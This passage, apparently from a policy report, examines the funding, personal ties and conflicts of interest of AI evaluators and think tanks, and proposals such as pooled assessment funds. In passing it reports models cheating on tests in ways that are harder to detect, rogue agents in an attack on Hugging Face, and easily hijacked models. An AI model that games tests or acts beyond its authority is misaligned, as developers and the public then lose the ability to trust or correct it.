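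Thierer proposed a moratorium a year before the House passed one, but many others wanted it too. Technology companies and investors were campaigning against state rules, and spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026).

### Government testers as a check

An official who hears conflicting technical claims can ask the government's own specialists to test them. UK AISI, for example, has studied cheating by models. According to Mondaq, its findings suggest that more capable models may cheat in ways that are more damaging and harder to detect. The findings give ministers separate evidence that models cheat outside METR's tests too, though they don't confirm METR's figures on GPT-5.6 Sol.

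In September 2025, CAISI compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones and reported that DeepSeek's were less capable and much easier to hijack. Like METR, CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission to test its models. The US commerce secretary presented the results as proof of American leadership. A government institute may be independent of AI companies but still answer to a minister who wants to use its findings to promote a message.

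Governments can also use information that outside experts aren't allowed to see. METR recommended in 2025 that NIST get help from government specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, because tests in these areas are likely to involve classified material. A think tank could give general advice on such a test but might not learn the result.

Legislators benefit when an institute publishes its findings. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), by the director of the Frontier Model Forum, cites UK AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Because UK AISI is a public body that had published its result, members of the House subcommittee could look it up instead of relying on an industry representative's description.

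The institutes are less useful for checking how a company behaved. After the Hugging Face attack, Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, pointed out that no US agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They proposed a federal body that could demand documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. Senator Maria Cantwell also spoke of the need for strong federal testing at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing shortly after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

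### How to test a claim of influence

Researchers can measure some kinds of influence by counting citations. To study US policy documents, Kim and colleagues used Overton, a database that records which policy documents and scientific papers each document cites. They classified think tanks as left-leaning, right-leaning or non-ideological, mainly by the think tanks' positions on bills, membership of a conservative network and mission statements. They then checked whether congressional committees cited different think tanks when control of the chamber changed, after allowing for the subject and the year.

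Their coefficients imply that under Democratic control, House committee documents had about 51% higher odds of citing a left-leaning think tank and about 20% lower odds of citing a right-leaning one. In the Senate, the odds of citing a left-leaning think tank were about 38% higher under the Democrats, with no clear change for right-leaning ones. The House figures therefore support the study's conclusion that committees favour think tanks on the majority's side, but the Senate figures support it only for left-leaning think tanks.

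A citation shows that a document's writers knew about a source, but not that it changed their minds. They may even have cited it to disagree. Kim and colleagues counted who cited whom but didn't assess how accurately the citing writers described their sources. They note that influence also comes through staff moves, lobbying and private briefings.

Citation data can miss advice that researchers share privately, such as a plan that Politico uncovered. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of a network of policy groups. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he made this request because the plan wasn't final.

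Citations can also credit the wrong organisation. Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (July 2026) linked to research by RAND and Redwood Research. If a senator's office had taken a point from that research through the letter and cited only Public Citizen, the original researchers would have gone uncredited.

Document tracing follows one idea in more detail. A researcher collects dated versions of a proposal and a law, looks for unusual phrases, definitions or numbers they share, and works out which came first. The researcher then looks for an earlier text that both could have copied, and for direct evidence such as emails, acknowledgements or interviews with the people who wrote the law.

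To judge whether a think tank's advice influenced a law, it is essential to check whether an earlier text proposed the same policy. If Congress passed a law in 2027 requiring developers to report large training runs, it would resemble METR's 2025 reply to the White House, but it would also resemble Biden's executive order, which METR did not write. The think tank and the legislators may also be reacting to the same event, or a legislator may have asked the think tank to write up a policy the legislator already wanted.

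Hawley's investigation of OpenAI is one of the clearer cases of an outside evaluator influencing a legislator, because he evidently used both the findings and the gaps in METR's assessment of the Hugging Face attack. He cited the assessment in a letter to Altman on 9 September 2026. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reported that he asked 16 detailed questions. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) noted that he also drew attention to what the assessors had been unable to do, including question the model behind most of the attack.

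METR is less likely to have changed his general view of regulation, because he had already backed licences for advanced AI in 2023. He also wrote that OpenAI had known about the agents' rogue behaviour and let the tests continue, although the assessment had not established when the company found out.

The argument about the American superintelligence bill relied more on resemblance. Ji pointed out that both bills and ControlAI's policy plan combine a national ban, an authority that decides which systems the ban covers, and a push for a global treaty. But anyone who wanted to ban a technology worldwide might come up with the same design. The reports in TIME and Wired that ControlAI consulted on the bill are better evidence, although they support a smaller claim. Sanders and Casar could show how much of the text came from ControlAI by publishing any draft the group sent them alongside their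 own.

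## Who pays the experts and what ties them to the companies

Senators usually know who employs the experts they question, but seldom know who funds those employers. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026), the widest survey of funding for model testing, traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders.

### The funders behind 519 evaluations

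Developers ran about 353 (68%) of the 519 evaluations themselves. A small group of outside evaluators, who appear in several developers' cards, ran the other 166 or so. Some of these evaluators received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. Much of the funding came from a few charitable, corporate and government sources.

The 68% is a share of evaluations and doesn't measure effort or influence. A quick automatic benchmark counts as much as three weeks of work by METR, and developers can run many quick benchmarks.

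The study also found that funding was significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance. This kind of test measures how often a random allocation would be at least as lopsided as the real one. Suppose there are six evaluators and four funders of equal size, each evaluator has one funder, and one funder backs five of the six. If each evaluator's funder were chosen at random, some funder would back five or more only about 1.9% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold for significance. Four out of six would not be significant, because a result at least that lopsided happens by chance about 15% of the time.

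The answer depends on how chance is defined. If Alder gave half of the field's money, and each evaluator's funder were drawn at random in proportion to how much each funder gives, Alder would back at least five of the six evaluators about 11% of the time. Grant-makers also specialise on purpose, so a pattern stronger than chance would be unsurprising. A statistically significant result suggests that the field depends heavily on a few funders, but not that they influence what evaluators find.

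The map includes only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose, so it could overstate or understate a funder's dominance. If four of the evaluators in the example also took undisclosed money from a second funder, Alder would be less dominant than it looked. If the sixth evaluator's funder was only passing on Alder's money, Alder would in effect fund all six. A map of funders also leaves out the shares staff own, the jobs they hope to get and their friendships.

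### METR's donors

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Commitments may cover several years, so the annual figure of $142 million that some coverage got by doubling this amount probably overstates METR's yearly income. For its first large grant, METR reported in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) that it would receive about $17 million of the $38 million that a group of donors had given for joint work with RAND.

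METR's named supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Sijbrandij Foundation and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. It also thanks pooled funds and donors who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its list doesn't give amounts. In *Funders*, Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, gives the date and size of every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

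METR has tightened its rules on donations from AI developers' employees. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an earlier forum post, its founder Beth Barnes wrote that METR was open to such donations, but would exclude senior decision-makers and keep the total below half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier developer.

METR still accepts free use of companies' models. SE Gyges, a newsletter writer, objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that this usage is worth millions of dollars and is the main thing AI companies sell, so refusing only cash doesn't make METR independent. The objection is fair, but METR's reliance on developers for access is probably a bigger problem than the money. METR valued its free use of OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face investigation at about $400,000, less than 0.6% of the $71 million.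 It could have paid that amount, but it could not have bought access to an unreleased model that the developer did not want to show it.

Anthropic says its evaluators should not depend on it operationally, but anyone who tests unreleased models has to rely on the developer for access.

### The charge that Anthropic's money pays its assessor

Two days after Dario Amodei suggested METR as an embedded evaluator, Bass (2026), a Substack writer, accused METR of depending financially on Anthropic's success and described it as "on Anthropic's payroll". He argued that the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic shares and pays for most of the network of AI safety organisations, including METR, so METR cannot risk harming Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported that his post had nearly 5 million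 views and noted that Protos had not checked the claim.

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, did invest in Anthropic. He replied to Bass that their foundation holds all the shares and that the couple gets no personal benefit from them. Bass's figure for the shares' value is less certain because it is the top of a range. Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million in November 2025 and later at up to 0.8% of the company, which would be worth $7.7 billion at the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's May 2026 funding round.

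He also wrote that the shares make up most of the portfolio of Good Ventures Foundation, the couple's charity. The foundation's latest tax filing showed $10.1 billion in assets and did not list Anthropic by name. If none of the $7.7 billion in shares was included in that figure, they would be about 43% of the total. They would be a majority only if the filing already included a good part of them or the other assets had since shrunk.

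Good Ventures is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, pointed out that the Anthropic shares did not go to Coefficient. This is a narrow answer, because Coefficient relies on the couple's money whichever charity holds the shares. His better defence is that nearly all of the roughly $7 billion Coefficient has directed came from the couple's Facebook fortune, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

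Coefficient's link to METR is indirect. Gyges found that METR's recent funding included $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had funded. He suspected that Coefficient had always meant the money for METR, but said he couldn't prove it. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million, it makes up about 14% of that total.

These figures can be used to estimate how much METR would lose by hurting Anthropic. If a harsh report cut the company's value by 10%, the foundation's stake would fall by about $770 million at most, or roughly 4% of its assets. If the foundation then reduced every grant in proportion, a $10 million grant would shrink by a little over $400,000. METR could lose more if an annoyed funder stopped paying altogether, but there is no evidence that any funder has threatened this.

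Anthropic's investors have more direct ties to METR than the ones Bass describes. When Anthropic announced its first funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt as a participant. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. METR thanks both organisations. An investment in 2021 doesn't show that either man still owns shares, or that he has ever asked METR for anything. But wealthy people who worried about AI early on tended to fund both safety research and Anthropic, and METR would struggle to raise a large budget without money from any of them.

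Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) reports that, across the industry, many of the investors speeding up AI also pay for work on its dangers. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold its shares, but the rule as worded doesn't cover shares held by the evaluators' donors.

Personal ties are easier to document than financial dependence. Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Coefficient, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Dario Amodei once shared a house with Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center later hosted the team that became METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also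 hosts some of them.

Gyges thinks these ties are a more serious problem than the money. He argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would have to give up the audit. The comparison is a good one for individual assessors, but it doesn't show that the six METR employees at Anthropic have such relationships. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it could not remove.

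Redwood Research has a more direct link to Coefficient, which gave it $36,566,000 in November 2025. Redwood's chief scientist then helped investigate OpenAI. If that money did create a bias towards Anthropic, he would have had a reason to be hard on OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. Critics of the network have mostly worried that evaluators will be too lenient, but a tie to one company may also make an evaluator unfair to another.

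When asked about the network's reputation, Berger told Semafor's editor, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). He noted that Coefficient also funds some of the same subjects as the OpenAI Foundation. Smith described Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expected it to be one of two main channels for the money from their shares.

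That money could make Bass's accusation more accurate. All seven Anthropic co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledges at about $37.8 billion in total when Anthropic was worth $380 billion, and the company's valuation has since more than doubled. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, another forum post, asks what happens when an AI company's staff become the main funders of the organisations meant to oversee it.

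METR's ban on gifts from developers' employees would only partly prevent their money from reaching it. If an Anthropic founder gave money to Coefficient, and Coefficient independently chose to fund METR, the founder would not have directed the donation. The Next Web pointed out that if the shares of AI companies fell sharply, the budget for checking those companies would fall too.

### Policy groups and company money

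Companies also pay some experts directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, and that the company admitted when announcing this that pooled or government funding would be better. Technology companies have long funded Washington think tanks, including some that argue for lighter regulation. Google, for example, has given money to ITIF and the R Street Institute.

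Corporate support doesn't make an argument wrong. The strength of Adam Thierer's case at R Street against a patchwork of state laws depends on what those laws would cost small developers, whoever pays his salary. It is harder to tell whether sponsorship affects what a think tank decides not to publish.

One of the few public cases comes from antitrust policy. In 2017, the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, parted with Barry Lynn and his team after he praised a European fine on Google. The New York Times reported that Google, its chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had given New America more than $21 million since 1999. The paper also published an email from New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, warning Lynn that he was putting other people's funding at risk. Slaughter denied that Google had caused the dismissal and blamed Lynn's refusal to work openly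 with colleagues. Her email shows that she was thinking about a donor's reaction, even if Google never asked for anything.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and the power of the companies behind it, refuses corporate donors, which removes one motive to be kind to technology companies. Foundations pay for its work, and it says they generally do not earmark money for particular projects or influence its findings. But AI Now campaigns against the industry's current direction, and foundations that agree with it are presumably more likely to support it. Like R Street, it could disappoint its donors, though in its case with a favourable finding about AI.

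RAND has a wider range of funders. Its *How We're Funded* reports more than 380 clients, grant-makers and donors, and US government agencies sponsor much of the research. No single company could easily threaten an organisation with so many sources of income. RAND's dependence on the defence and security agencies might matter more if it had to judge one of their AI systems.

Readers can sometimes learn almost nothing about an organisation's funding from its name. Nathan Leamer has commented on AI policy as executive director of the Digital First Project, which describes itself as a non-profit that promotes internet access and market-friendly policies. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* found that no such legal entity exists. Leamer told the publication that Digital First is a project of American Resolve, a non-profit founded by a vice president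 of the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory. Leamer was also a vice president at the firm at the time.

Tax filings showed where the money went:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| American Resolve's revenue | $505,000 | $547,000 |
| Its spending | $266,405 | $399,473 |
| Paid to Targeted Victory | $200,405 (75%) | $344,038 (86%) |

The filings do not name the donors, and Leamer did not provide a list. In 2022, the Washington Post reported that Meta had hired Targeted Victory to turn the public against TikTok. Digital First ran advertisements against TikTok in early 2023. The timing suggests a possible link, but the filings do not show that Meta paid for the advertisements.

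Leamer later became head of Build American AI, the advocacy arm of an industry-backed political network, and oversaw a $10 million campaign for a federal law that would override state AI rules. He replied that Transformer and its staff had been funded by, and had worked for, organisations committed to "an ideological crusade", but he did not address the filings. Transformer and its publisher, the Tarbell Center, do have funders with a position on AI safety, but Transformer publishes its donors' names, so readers can take them into account. On the other side of the dispute, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation.

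### Careers and a common outlook

Evaluators need people who know how frontier models are built, and most of those people learned it at a developer. Beth Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before she founded METR, and the staff includes others from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Several prominent METR employees came from Coefficient. The organisations also share people with one another. Ryan Greenblatt took part in the Hugging Face investigation as Redwood's chief scientist, and METR, the other outside organisation in that investigation, now lists him among its technical staff.

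People also move in the other direction. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studied AI risk for the grant-maker, announced his new job in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Readers debated whether he should accept shares in the company. One commenter thought declining them might send a good signal but doubted it would improve his judgement much. Another had made a binding pledge to give half of their own shares to charity. Such a pledge reduces how much the owner personally gains if the share price rises, but the owner may still want it to rise so that the charities receive more.

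The best-known case of a company leader objecting to a think-tank paper on AI is the 2023 clash over Helen Toner, who worked at CSET and sat on OpenAI's board. That October, CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, which she wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels, about how governments and companies can make their promises credible. *Decoding Intentions* praised Anthropic for delaying its chatbot's release and suggested that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had spurred other companies to cut corners.

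Sam Altman told colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner over the paper, according to the New York Times. He thought it was dangerous for OpenAI because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company and criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis. She later said that Altman had lied to other directors to try to remove her. The board dismissed him on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and Toner left the board.

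The paper was not the only cause of the dismissal. Altman's anger came too late to change what it said, but could discourage the next researcher who holds a position at a company from publishing similar criticism. The paper also praised Anthropic, and Toner's employer, CSET, had started in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, whose main donors later invested in Anthropic. Readers could therefore suspect Toner of favouring OpenAI because she helped to govern it, or Anthropic because of CSET's funding, though the paper's criticism of OpenAI makes the first suspicion hard to sustain.

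Shared beliefs may shape research without anyone applying pressure. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community produces knowledge and recruits members through online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They mainly argue that these activities reinforce one another. A student might read about extinction risk on a forum, get career advice from people who share that concern, win a prize for an essay on it and take a job at a funded research group. Members then move into companies, universities and policy organisations.

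This qualitative work is good at showing how a group comes to treat certain questions as important, but it can't show that the group's answers are wrong. Other scientific fields also train newcomers to care about particular problems. The Hugging Face attack gave everyone a reason to take rogue agents seriously, regardless of which forum they had read.

Kevin Wei and colleagues approached the subject from the industry's side. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), they interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit at the public's expense. The interviewees most often mentioned these channels of influence:

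| Channel | In practice | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which issues officials treat as urgent | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research through money or resources | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials get to know | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' deference to prestigious people | 7 |
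| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

The interviewees mostly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favour some goals too heavily. The numbers count the experts who raised each channel and don't measure how often companies use it or whether it works. Seventeen people can't represent the whole field, and those who deal with lobbyists every day may notice lobbying more than subtler forms of influence.

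### Has a tie changed a finding?

No published comparison appears to show that a financial or personal tie changed the conclusion of an AI evaluation. The best evidence of any effect is METR's admissions that concern for its relations with companies affected some drafting and redactions, and that it held back certain unflattering claims. These admissions suggest that dependence on access can soften a report, but not that it has changed a result.

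OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems created by the evaluator Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored more than 25% on the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role, and Epoch admitted that it should have been more open.

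The following April, Epoch ran its own test of the released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%. It noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different set of problems, so the gap doesn't show that either score was false. But Epoch was willing to publish a much lower score than OpenAI, its customer, had announced. The secrecy damaged trust more than anything known about the results did.

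Bass's accusation is difficult to test in this way because any finding about Anthropic would fit it. If METR depends on Anthropic's share price, it might play down the risks to protect the company, or exaggerate them to make the models look powerful. Protos referred to METR's "curiously positive safety reviews", while Bass complained of alarm.

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that developers have learned to use somewhat frightening test results to their advantage, for instance by choosing what to feature in system cards. This can cast suspicion on evaluators who did nothing to encourage it. It also means that a company's critics cannot assume an alarming report was unwelcome to the company.

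To test whether ties to a company affect assessors' judgment, researchers could give the same test records, with the company's name removed, to assessors with and without ties to it and compare their ratings of the risk. Repeating published evaluations would help too, but few people do. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked whether ten alignment papers cited any independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of their main claim, and none did. Only one person coded the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share that cite such a check could still be as high as 28%.

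### Evidence from medicine, tobacco and factory audits

Other fields have enough studies to compare sponsored research with the rest. Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers on drug and medical device studies for the Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that a product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Standard checks of study design did not explain the difference. Companies may sponsor studies of products that are more likely to succeed, but they may also compare their products with weak alternatives or leave disappointing results unpublished.

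The effect can be far larger when a company's survival depends on the answer. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

These comparisons with medicine apply most directly to research that AI companies pay for and help to design. The sponsor of a drug trial can choose the question, what the treatment is compared with and sometimes whether to publish. An AI developer has some of the same control even when it doesn't pay the evaluator, because it decides which model and records to share, and when. METR's refusal of company money therefore removes only part of the influence that sponsors have in medicine. Unlike a drug company, which usually wants one kind of answer, an AI developer may benefit from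 a report that its model is powerful as well as from one that it is safe.

Paid evaluators such as Accenture have a closer parallel in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who checked their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) had other inspectors repeat the measurements and found that 59% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, while the auditors had reported 7%. Auditors were much more truthful when the researchers assigned them at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked their readings, so the change in payment may not explain all of the improvement.

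Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* draws the same lesson about financial dependence from the collapse of the energy company Enron, which had paid its auditor large fees. But one scandal cannot show how often dependence corrupts an audit. Gujarat's auditors took readings that someone else could repeat the following week, whereas a wrong judgement about whether a model might deceive its developer could go unnoticed for years, so an assessor would risk less by being lenient.

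Psychologists have studied whether researchers' beliefs, apart from money, influence their results. Researchers who compare two kinds of psychotherapy often prefer one of them, perhaps because they trained in it. Thomas Munder and colleagues (2013) combined 30 earlier analyses and found a correlation of about 0.26 between researchers' preferences and their results. The correlation is modest, and some researchers may prefer a therapy because it works better. Still, researchers at METR, AI Now or R Street could have similar preferences about AI risk even if they own no shares and take no company money, and a list of donors would not reveal those preferences.

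## Rules meant to keep outside assessment independent

Rules can address assessors' money, shares and contracts, because these leave records that someone can check, but they can't stop assessors from having opinions about AI. Evaluators have written some rules for themselves, and the EU and several American states have begun to add others.

AEF-1, the evaluators' common standard, dates from December 2025 and sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce's launch notice, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes as a network of independent evaluation organisations working in the public interest. SecureBio, a member that helped develop the standard, has published an account of how it follows AEF-1 on access, conflicts of interest, freedom of analysis, openness about methods and protection of sensitive information. The standard is voluntary,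 and some of the people who wrote it have to work under it. They know what developers will agree to, but they also have a reason not to make the rules too hard to meet.

### Disclosing a tie or removing it

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt. It keeps evaluators' ties to developers from staying hidden, as OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath benchmark did at first. But the ties remain, and readers have to work out how much they matter. SecureBio says in every public report whether a developer paid for the work and discloses other possible conflicts of interest. METR's policy also requires it to disclose any conflict it could not remove, but METR decides which conflicts those are, so readers have to trust its judgement on that as well.

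Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. They exaggerated more when they knew the guessers would learn about this incentive, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Professional assessors have reputations to protect and may behave better, but the result is still a reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

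Recusal removes people with a conflict of interest from an assessment. Under AEF-1, people should not evaluate a company if they or an immediate family member directly hold shares in it, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). This is one of the clearer rules because shares are easy to define and check. It doesn't cover shares held by the evaluating organization's donors, or an assessor's friendships at the company or hopes of working there.

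An evaluation organisation could go further than recusal and ban its staff from holding developers' shares. A recused employee still has a financial interest in the company and works beside the people assessing it. But a ban would exclude some of the people who know the developers best. Former employees often own shares, which can be hard to sell if the company isn't listed on a stock exchange.

The January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends mandatory disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. Without a cooling-off period, someone who has just left a developer might have to judge their own work or that of former colleagues. Even after the period ends, they may still have friends at the developer.

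Assessors can also become biased as they grow familiar with a company during their work, so Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating them. US law already requires this of accountants, who may lead the audit of a listed company for at most five years in a row. Five years would be a long time in AI, where leading developers release a new model about every two months by Kalkar and colleagues' count. An assessor who stayed that long would see about 30 releases. With a shorter limit, though, new assessors would more often have to learn how the company's internal systems work.

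### Fees and repeat business

SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the costs of an assessment, but never agrees to funding that depends on the results. Kalkar and colleagues would bar extra pay both for favourable results and for finding more failures, since the latter would reward exaggeration. They would pay evaluators at agreed milestones, such as the end of data collection and delivery of the final report.

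An evaluator paid a fixed fee still wants the next contract. Suppose it charges $400,000 per assessment and a developer releases six models a year. The evaluator gains nothing on any one contract by being lenient, but it could lose $2.4 million a year if the developer responds to a harsh report by hiring another evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another.

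*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard terms of engagement to keep companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. If every auditor asks for the same access and publication rights, a company can't find a less demanding one by comparing contracts. It could still choose an auditor with a reputation for mild conclusions.

Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess, as American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. A large consulting company like Accenture could lose more money under this rule than it would earn from the assessment fee.

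METR avoids these problems by taking no money from AI companies. It also bans gifts from their employees, but the ban doesn't mention former employees, so it seems to allow a gift from someone who left with a large stake in a company METR assesses.

### Access and publication

Financial independence from a developer is of limited use to an evaluator who can't access the model. Charnock and colleagues recommend that contracts set out clear access rights, so that a developer can't restrict access once a review has started or block an assessor from following up a worrying finding. They admit it may be hard to foresee everything an assessor will need.

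Under AEF-1, SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will use, and for another without safety filters or safety training. It says in its public report which versions it received and whether they were good enough. This helps readers judge the result, but SecureBio can only ask for access. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says its members arrange outside assessment "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to them.

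Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator file a plan before testing begins, listing the information it needs and why. If the company objected, it would have to suggest an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. "Insufficient evidence" would be a valid finding, so a company couldn't pass by withholding records.

The EU has come closest to a legal right of access, though for its own officials rather than evaluators in general. The AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models or appoint independent experts to do it. Draft rules from 2026 specify what this access can include. In comments welcoming the draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026) said the access covers the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the infrastructure that runs the model and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. On paper,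 this is the employee-like access that Sam Altman promised outside assessors, but the company would be legally required to provide it and couldn't negotiate.

Evaluators also need the right to publish what they find. SecureBio controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. Developers see them in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they may not remove results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. If SecureBio leaves something out, it says whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

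SecureBio says it follows these principles for every model assessment, but it needs Anthropic's approval to publish its current work on a chapter of the company's risk report. SecureBio may not count such a review as a model assessment. If it does, the contract gives SecureBio less freedom to publish than its policy calls for.

Even an assessor with full publication rights will have to keep some evidence confidential. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that the complete report go to the company's executives and board, and in some cases to regulators, while the public receives a summary. The summary would use four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how far readers can rely on the result. At the lowest level, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the highest, they can rule out significant deception by the company.

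The paper treats level 1 as the best of current practice and recommends that the most advanced developers move to level 2 soon. It describes levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible. A company could therefore pass an audit today even if the auditors could not rule out that it had misled them, and stating the audit's level would make this clear to readers. The paper also recommends that audit conclusions should lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, for example after the company changes the model.

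### A fund that picks the assessor

Most of these safeguards leave the developer free to choose its assessor. Under an earlier proposal, published by Tech Policy Press, frontier companies would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, so that an evaluator's income would depend less on any one company. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the first members and provide some of the initial money. But the Forum is an industry body, and companies that join the fund voluntarily could presumably leave it.

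Kalkar and colleagues' November 2026 proposal would make payment compulsory. They call the assessors independent verification organisations (IVOs), which could be large firms, small non-profits or single consultants. A designation body, inside or outside government, would license IVOs for particular kinds of work, check a sample of their assessments and withdraw licences from those that performed badly, but it would not carry out assessments itself.

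A separate fund administrator would handle the money. Companies would pay in advance, with higher fees for more difficult assessments. Licensed IVOs would then bid for the work by submitting test plans. A committee with fixed terms and conflict-of-interest rules would first reject bids that fell short on expertise or security, then compare the rest on price. The company could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict or lacked a qualification, but could not choose a replacement.

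The IVO would give its full report to the company and the designation body. A regulator or court would also receive it if the company had to correct something. The public would get a structured statement of the assessment's scope, result and limits. If the company disputed the findings, a panel of other IVOs would review them, and money set aside in the fund would pay for the review. Kalkar and colleagues want the findings to serve as evidence for regulators, courts, insurers and buyers, but the IVO would not decide whether the company could release the model.

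This would remove most of an evaluator's reason to please a particular developer. But the evaluator would then depend on the designation body, which could revoke its licence, and on the fund administrator, which would be part of that body but have separate governors. An evaluator that displeased both might have nowhere else to find work.

Companies could still influence a fund they pay for. Kalkar and colleagues cite the fees that drug companies have paid since 1992 towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the agency negotiates the terms with the industry beforehand. Drug companies don't choose their reviewers, but they bargain over how the review programme works. AI has fewer payers, and if five developers contributed equally, one that refused to pay and fought the fee in court would hold back a fifth of the money.

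Kalkar and colleagues belong to organisations that work on AI evaluation, some of which might bid for work from such a fund. That doesn't make the design bad, but before a legislature sets the fees, it should hear from people who would not receive the money.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar approach to licensing, with a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the accounting firms that audit listed American companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and government would approve its standards. The paper is less definite about how auditors should be paid, and calls for urgent work on payment methods that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

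### What the laws and the accord require

No rule in force uses a pooled fund. The details of the American laws below come from Kalkar and colleagues' survey of legislation up to October 2026.

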